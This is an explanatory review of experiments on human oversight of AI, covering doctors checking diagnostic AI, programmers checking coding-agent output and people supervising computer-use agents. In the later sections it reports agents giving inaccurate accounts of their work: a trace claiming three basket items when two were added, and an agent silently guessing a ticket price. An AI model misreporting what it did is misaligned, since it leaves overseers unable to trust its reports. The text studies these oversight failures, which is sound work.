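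In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers call all 48 physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced. Participants read in the instructions that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation tests. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and see it plotted as a graph, but they got no feedback on whether their answers were right.

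The researchers had chosen the AI's recommendations by hand. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5 percent mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5 percent said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so participants were still neutral about a system that was wrong every time.

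Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these unaided answers stayed about the same throughout, so harder recordings can't explain the decline. From the second block onwards, participants' final answers were less accurate than the unaided ones. Some people must have classified a sound correctly, then switched to the wrong answer after seeing the AI's.

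Schlicker and colleagues propose two criteria for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, and they should do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants scored 81 percent when the AI alone would have scored 90, so their checking made the results worse. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. Beating the AI is a weak test when the AI is failing, since almost anyone can do better than a system that is always wrong. It is more useful when the AI is good, because it shows whether the human check adds anything.

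People can also err by ignoring good advice from AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which physicians scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

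### Why judging first did not help

Cognitive forcing means making people form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help participants catch the AI's errors. In the last of the four blocks, participants who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 percent of the time. This gap could be due to chance, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the published figures, is about 7 points. Over all four blocks, the groups did about equally well. Judging first clearly did not help, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

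Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. As the AI got worse, people who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

Some arithmetic shows why self-doubt was reasonable at first. Suppose a participant is right 80 percent of the time unaided, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. With only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

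disagreement rate = a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)

Here a is the AI's accuracy and h is the participant's. The term a(1 − h) covers the cases in which only the AI is right.

| | AI accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten cases | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described to participants | 96% | 2.2 | 86% |
| Block 1 | 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| Block 2 | 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| Block 3 | 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
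| Block 4 | 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

Anyone who believed the 96 percent figure should have deferred to the AI in each disagreement, because the AI would be right in 86 percent of them if the figure were correct. The evidence against the AI was the number of disagreements, which by the last block would have been more than three times what the participant had reason to expect. Judging first makes each disagreement obvious, but it doesn't show who is wrong. Most participants rated their own skill with a stethoscope as average, and they could easily have taken the disagreements as a sign that they were doing badly.

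Earlier evidence for cognitive forcing was more encouraging. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people a nutrition task with a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its recommendation, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. With all three methods, people were less likely to follow wrong advice than when they were simply shown the recommendation with an explanation. But people rated the most effective methods lowest, which could make them hard to keep in use.

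The order also mattered when people diagnosed skin conditions. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Physicians deferred most when the recommendation came first with an explanation written by a language model.

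An explanation of an AI's advice can mislead people even after they have made their own judgement. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students which of five drugs to prescribe in each of 15 cases. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, then saw GPT-4o's advice and could revise their answer. Adding an explanation to the advice raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average gain was about 3.3 points because the advice was right 73 percent of the time. Explanations made students more confident even when the advice was wrong.

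Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty helped, for example as "70% medication B, 30% medication A". Showing uncertainty made the explanations more harmful. Wrong advice with an explanation lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points in this format, compared with 3.1 points when the AI named a single drug.

These experiments differ in their tasks and participants, so they can't settle when cognitive forcing works. Judging first may stop the AI's answer from shaping how people look at the evidence, without giving them a reason to keep a sound answer once the AI has contradicted it. That would fit most of the results. Judging first may also keep doctors in practice. Sánchez reports a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4 percent afterwards.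 The study only compared the two periods, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall.

### Experience and training

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. After ten correct suggestions, it was wrong on 12 of the next 40 images.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
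|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy, so a hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI got right couldn't tell who would catch its errors. When the AI was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. But the experiment doesn't show how often the same people would have misread those 12 images without the AI's suggestions, so the AI may not have caused every error.

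The skin study also found that wrong advice misled experienced people less. When wrong advice came with a fluent explanation, lay people's accuracy fell by about 21 percent while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. But knowledge did not always help. In the prescribing experiment, wrong explanations did the most harm to students who knew more and were suitably unsure of their answers, lowering their scores by 12.4 points.

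Training people to use AI is not enough to prevent these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

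Physicians given sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. These scores cover all six cases, but the second group saw errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case they affected. The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent in each group consulted it.

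The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the study gave written cases to clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing clinicians how the biased model had reached its predictions recovered only about 2 of the lost points, which could easily be chance.

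A specific warning may make people more alert than a general course does. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with help from a biased AI. Of those warned that it could make mistakes, 93 percent later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 percent of those not warned. Most people noticed errors even without a warning, which suggests that these errors were easier to spot than wrong advice about heart sounds.

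### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested 223 physicians in two online experiments. They treated 60 invented patients with an invented drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. Unlike the heart-sound participants, who never learned the right answers, the physicians saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

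In the first experiment, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, whether they were labelled "high" or "low". Physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "high" patients but only 56 percent of the "low" ones. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones. The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

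The physicians' own choices made the labels look right. They treated fewer of the "low" patients, so fewer of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65 percent of "high" patients would have recovered, compared with 48 percent of "low" patients. To discover the error, a physician had to leave out the untreated patients and compare the treated ones, who recovered equally often in both groups.

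The second experiment did not have that trap. The drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of "high" patients and 37 percent of "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. They had left only about seven of the 30 "high" patients untreated, so they had little chance to see that people recovered without the drug.

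Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. Physicians had no medical histories and were not told whether anyone had tested the AI, and many may have assumed that someone had. How often they gave the drug did not clearly depend on how reliable they thought the AI was. The result still matters for oversight. Operators may not learn about a system's errors from what happens next if they act on its advice in a way that hides the evidence, though people often assume that they will.

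### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

Teachers in Greece did not fully correct grading errors, even ones they could find by counting. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct parts, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested grade to a colleague or an AI, then asked the teachers what grade they would give.

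The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' grades were from the fair grade. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Suggested grade | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected a harsh grade less fully when they thought it came from an AI. The paper reports a gap of 22 percent after adjusting for differences such as teachers' subjects and experience. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14 percent. For lenient grades, whether teachers thought the grade came from an AI made no statistically significant difference.

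The label mattered much less than the suggested grade itself. Even when a harsh grade came from a colleague, teachers ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade, nearly half of the original error. Some teachers may have disagreed that each part was worth two points, but the label's effect was similar when Goulas and colleagues moved the fair grade up or down by a point. The larger problem is that any suggested grade pulls the reviewer towards it, and an organisation that worried only about excessive deference to AI would miss this.

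The AI label had a clear effect on harsh grades among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but no clear effect among those who were older, lacked a postgraduate degree or felt less confident. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap. The results don't support the idea that people who know technology well make better overseers.

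The paper's explanation for the effect is less convincing. It attributes about 73 percent of the effect on harsh grades to teachers believing that the AI was more competent. Yet it reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI, whether the grade was harsh or lenient. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

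### What laboratory error rates can say about practice

The AI was wrong on half of the heart sounds, and half of the recommendations in the flawed ChatGPT group contained errors. A hospital would probably stop using a system that failed so often, so doctors in a clinic may follow a different share of wrong advice than people did in these experiments. If errors are rarer, doctors have more reason to trust the AI and less practice at catching its mistakes, and the baggage-screening experiments suggest that they would miss a larger share. But doctors in a clinic have test results, colleagues and the patient in front of them, and they may be more careful when a real person could be hurt.

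Experiments are more useful for comparing the gain from good advice with the loss from bad advice. In Jabbour's study, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If those figures held in practice, a hospital whose AI alternated between the two would still gain accuracy on average as long as the AI was biased less than 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20 percent, of the time. But that average can hide serious harm if the errors all fall on one group of patients.

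In real clinics, doctors and a well-tested AI can work well together. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists reading each image in the usual way found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, while radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 and spent 44 percent less effort on reading. Cancers found between screenings, which would include any the radiologists had missed, were no more common with AI, which meets the criterion of doing no worse than people alone. However, the AI in the trial was working properly, so the result can't show whether the radiologists would have noticed if it had begun to fail.

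Sánchez cites another medical AI whose users apparently did not notice that it performed poorly. Hospitals were already using the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when outside researchers tested it. Its score for telling patients with sepsis from those without was 0.63, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect such failures, because they can monitor many cases at once. The earlier arithmetic supports this. When the AI's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 percent, the expected number of disagreements in ten cases rises from 2.6 to 4.4, which could easily be due to chance. In 100 cases it rises from 26 to 44, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A hospital could detect this change within days by pooling several doctors'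 cases, but only if the doctors had recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

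## Programmers checking a coding agent's silent defects

A coding agent writes and edits programs, and the programmer decides whether to accept the result. Programmers can check this work more easily than doctors can check a diagnosis, because they can run the program on any input and compare its answer with the one the task requires. But *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents in which the most common concern, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review.

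### Two silent defects each

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* tested whether people find silent defects. Thirty-six participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. The order varied between participants.

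Before handing in a program, participants had to get it through automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. Programs with silent defects passed, while those with visible failures did not, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that a program met every requirement. Participants could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

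They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39 percent.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Lists each member in only one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Show each machine's current status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
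| Order a waiting list | Uses a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

The hardest defect was a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the agent's code merged a class that ended at 10:00 with one that started at 10:00. Because the defects varied so much in difficulty, the 39 percent figure describes only these six and is not a general detection rate for programmers.

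### Why a generic test passes

In the billing task, the program had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored both. This table uses invented amounts to show what different tests would reveal.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective program |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
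| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

The $40 charge alone shows only that the program can read a charge. Adding a cancelled charge tests a requirement that the program meets. Only the refund exposes the defect, so a programmer who relied on the other two tests would miss it, however many times they ran them. The operator at Texas City made a similar mistake when he assumed the level was normal because an alarm had not sounded. A silent alarm or a passing test is evidence against a fault only if that fault would have changed the result.

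The programmer also has to know what the answer should be. Someone who has read the requirements can see that $40 is wrong. Some participants instead asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests. This can help, but an agent that has mistaken refunds for cancellations might write a test that expects $40. That test would pass without providing independent evidence that the code is correct.

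### Where the checking stopped

The researchers used participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each person got with each silent defect.

| Stage reached | All tasks (71) | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
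| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed, including by another route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Participants fixed two defects without a targeted check, at least one of them by reading the code.

Participants left 43 defects in place. In 34 of these cases (79 percent), they never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In six of the 34, they relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they did only generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the program, and in five they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five of the 43 cases, participants had the evidence on screen but did not see what it meant. In the remaining four, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

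Participants usually had to think of the right test before there was decisive evidence of a defect, whereas on the Royal Majesty a second receiver displayed the correct position throughout the voyage. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found the defect. Another ran the available tests and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

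The boundaries between stages depend partly on judgement. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the participants' messages and test code, and agreed with the first on 75 percent of that sample. The findings on whether participants fixed the defect are therefore more reliable than those on exactly where their checking went wrong.

### Confidence, time and pauses

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed a silent defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Average confidence barely changed in the second round, although by then participants had seen the results for their first three programs.

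Some participants said they put in less effort because nothing important depended on the programs. That could explain why they checked so little, which may have been a sensible use of their time. It doesn't explain the high confidence, because someone who knowingly skips a check has reason to be less sure of the result.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for defects that participants fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants who gave themselves higher ratings overall did not generally check more. A manager could therefore learn something from a change in one programmer's ratings, but not much from comparing ratings between programmers.

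Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this gap may be the time needed to correct the code and test it again after finding a defect. More time also did not guarantee success, since participants spent longer on the class-times task, where only one of 12 fixed the defect, than on the billing task, where nine did.

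Participants also paused more on tasks where they fixed the defect, going without typing for 62 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual inputs during these pauses. Typing speed and how far they moved the cursor did not distinguish the two outcomes, so software that measured diligence by activity would have missed the difference.

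Gaze recordings from smart glasses were not a reliable sign of successful checking either. Overall, participants' gaze settled on fewer points per minute during tasks where they fixed the defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish successful from unsuccessful checking, or correct from defective code.

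More skilled programmers fixed a larger share of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

### Suspicion without a better search

Programmers might check code more carefully when they distrust its author, and many distrust AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed people who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. About 65 percent said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 11 percent trusted them more. More experienced reviewers were no more or less likely to trust the two differently.

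In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They showed 32 software practitioners human-written code with some passages labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent when the code was more complex. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading, so the researchers concluded that participants were no more thorough. The researchers did not measure whether participants found more faults.

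Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt printed above the labelled code, either as a requirement to check against or as background. A prompt can help a reviewer notice where the code differs from what someone asked for. It could have revealed the billing defect only if it specified how to treat refunds.

### Practice and visible failures

Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. About 91 percent did extra checking in each round. They improved most clearly at recognising the defect, which they did in 31 percent of tasks in the first round and 54 percent in the second. Among participants who produced evidence that revealed the defect, 11 of 15 understood it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

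Seeing their results between rounds may have helped participants. One who had expected to pass all three tasks started to suspect "a trap in the questions" after learning of a failure. But every participant got this feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. The three kinds of task also came in the same order in both rounds, so an observant participant could have guessed where the next silent defect would be.

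A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) when the task came straight after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9 percent). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

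This is weak evidence that the effect of a failure wears off so quickly. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six. Participants also fixed about two in five of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the extra care had just worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9 percent. Much of the drop could be because those six people happened to be worse at finding defects, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

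### Reviewing a short statement instead of a program

Some researchers have proposed having an AI write assertions, short lines of code that specify what must be true of a program's result. A programmer could then review the assertions instead of the whole program, and the computer would raise an error whenever the result violated one. This works only if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

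In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, judged whether AI-written assertions correctly described short functions. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with one assertion. They correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when their judgments were wrong.

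One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the incorrect assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of participants who saw this assertion identified it as incorrect, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Signal detection theory can show how much of this gap comes from a tendency to accept assertions. Programmers judged 49 percent of incorrect assertions to be wrong (the hit rate) and 26 percent of correct ones (the false alarm rate), which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about +0.3. They were therefore somewhat reluctant to object, but they mainly had difficulty telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. With the same sensitivity and no reluctance, they would have been right about 62 percent of the time on both kinds. Encouraging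 them to be more suspicious would mostly have replaced missed faults with false alarms.

As in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants took longer to find a fault than to miss one, averaging 123 seconds when they rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Ten other programmers then talked through their reasoning on five functions each. They often compared the assertion with the function's description clause by clause, which works well for spotting a missing requirement but less well for spotting a wrong detail. They also looked for counterexamples, inputs on which the assertion would fail, but usually to confirm an existing suspicion, so a programmer who suspects nothing may never try an input that reveals the fault.

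Plain-language explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Some explanations left out a condition in the assertion, and participants were less accurate with these than with exact explanations. They were also more confident with the incomplete explanations than with no explanation.

Experienced participants in this study did no better than others, unlike the advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. The two experiments used different tasks, and *Looks Fine to Me* had few participants at either end of the experience scale, so it is uncertain how much experience helps. The assertions came from older OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones are not necessarily easier to recognise.

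### The effort of checking

Checking AI-written code takes effort that programmers may not notice. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read short Java programs, sometimes with help from the chatbot Gemini. Every few seconds a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated, and they had to press a button. People respond more slowly to such signals when their main task demands more attention.

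Students responded 11.2 percent more slowly when they had the chatbot, although they rated the work as no more demanding. They were still about 7 percent slower during the quiz that followed, when they could no longer use it. The researchers excluded periods when students were typing, so the delay was not simply because the button was harder to reach. Quiz scores were high with or without AI, so there was little room for the chatbot to improve them. Some students skimmed the code or read the chatbot's explanation instead, and many said they checked its answers for complex programs but trusted them for simple ones. That habit is risky because simple programs can also be wrong, as the defects in *Looks Fine to Me* show.

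Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, studied how checking AI-generated code affects programmers over several tasks. Sixty people solved three Python problems without AI or with one of three versions of an assistant, all using the same model. One version suggested code as they typed, one worked through chat and one used structured prompts. AI assistance reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness, but participants also had to check and repair the code. This "verification load" partly accounted for how stress and fatigue grew from one task to the next.

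Fan and colleagues calculated verification load from failed runs, the time before the program first compiled, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. Pauses therefore add to the load in their measure, while in *Looks Fine to Me* they were associated with successful detection. Both can be true, because working out how a refund should affect a total takes time and effort. Designers who judged a coding assistant only by how much it reduced this load might favour one whose users were less tired because they had stopped looking for defects.

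## People supervising agents that use computers

Someone who asks an agent to compare prices, fill in a form or order a meal often can't test the result the way a programmer can test an agent's code by running it on a new input. They may have only the agent's account of its work and a result that looks reasonable. The account may be wrong, as it was in most of the agent's failures in the CURA study.

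### Plan, action, trace and result

People can supervise a computer-use agent by approving its plan or individual actions, reading its trace, or checking its result. Suppose a parent asks an agent how much the family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. The agent can't find the price of a child's ticket, so it guesses one.

| Method | What the parent would see |
|---|---|
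| Approving the plan | A sensible plan to find the prices and compare the totals |
| Approving single actions | No request, because reading web pages is harmless |
| Reading the trace | One line about an estimated price, among many other steps |
| Checking the result | A believable amount in dollars |

Only the trace shows that the agent guessed, and the parent would have to read the right line to notice. The parent could also check independently by opening the aquarium's own price list.

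Approving individual actions is more useful when the agent is about to pay, delete or send something. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the possible harm, so that ordinary browsing needs only a log and a later review, while high-impact actions need a preview or explicit approval. Someone also has to be available to answer approval requests. Microsoft's computer-use tool pauses its work until someone responds, and stops altogether if no one does within a time limit.

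### Errors people missed in the standard trace

The aquarium question comes from the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Magentic-UI, an interface in which an agent operates a web browser. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser while it works, and the agent must ask before doing anything irreversible. The trace lists every step, with screenshots and short summaries.

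Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with AI agents, ran three tasks at the same time. Besides the aquarium question, they asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket and to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. They could correct the agent or try again, yet 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

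The agent guessed the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the basket, but the basket held only two. The participant believed the trace. They could have found the error by looking in the basket, but not by reading the trace more carefully.

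Not every wrong result was a failure to notice, because some participants saw a problem and chose not to correct it. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Another knew that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought this was "probably good enough", which may have been reasonable for a list of recipes.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Eight of them wanted to do other work while the agent ran and check on it later. They would then have to work out from the trace what had happened while they were away.

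In the second study, 12 people, including eight from the first, judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text linked each claim to a screenshot. A "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With each kind, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one, and they could always open the full trace.

Participants judged the wrong answers correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show that the agent visited the right page without showing that it misread the page. Participants took longest with the specification,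 at 8.7 minutes per answer compared with 6.5 for the others. Each type of summary was used for different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the standard trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot.

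Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The counts in the first two rows below follow from the published averages.

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
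| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when identifying a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The accuracy gain was two more correct judgements out of 48, both on right answers that people no longer rejected. Participants identified just over half of the wrong answers with either interface. They did so about 41 seconds sooner with the new one, but were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

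With the standard trace, people who accepted an answer were much less sure of it when it was wrong than when it was right, so a cautious person could have taken their doubt as a reason to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases, which removed that warning.

These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time saved on identified errors includes zero, and the interval for accuracy is wide enough to include a real improvement. The interval for the rise in confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero.

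The ticks help to explain the result. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's trace, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the trace listed it as met, even if it was not. The ticks let people search the agent's account more quickly but gave them no new independent evidence. Similarly, the Royal Majesty's paper chart and radar map gave reassurance without independent evidence, because both used the same GPS position. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the highly visible ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

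Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. If an agent never looks at the best source, every line of its trace may still be true. One participant wanted to know whether the search was complete but said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

Many participants did the task themselves on the web, which either interface allowed. This may have hidden some of the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they would not put in as much effort in everyday life, where repeating the task would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

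### Preventing a bad action or correcting it

These studies mostly concern checks after the agent has finished. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent while it worked on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the task and how closely the person took part. The researchers measured how often the agent did something problematic and how often the 48 participants corrected the problem once it was visible.

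The strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people encountered than whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but the people supervising them did not get better at intervening to the same degree.

Agreeing on a plan first can still help a lot, even if the supervisor gets no better at noticing trouble. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent takes 40 problematic actions in 100 tasks and its supervisor corrects half of them, leaving 20. If agreeing on a plan first reduces the 40 to 20 and the supervisor still corrects half, only 10 remain.

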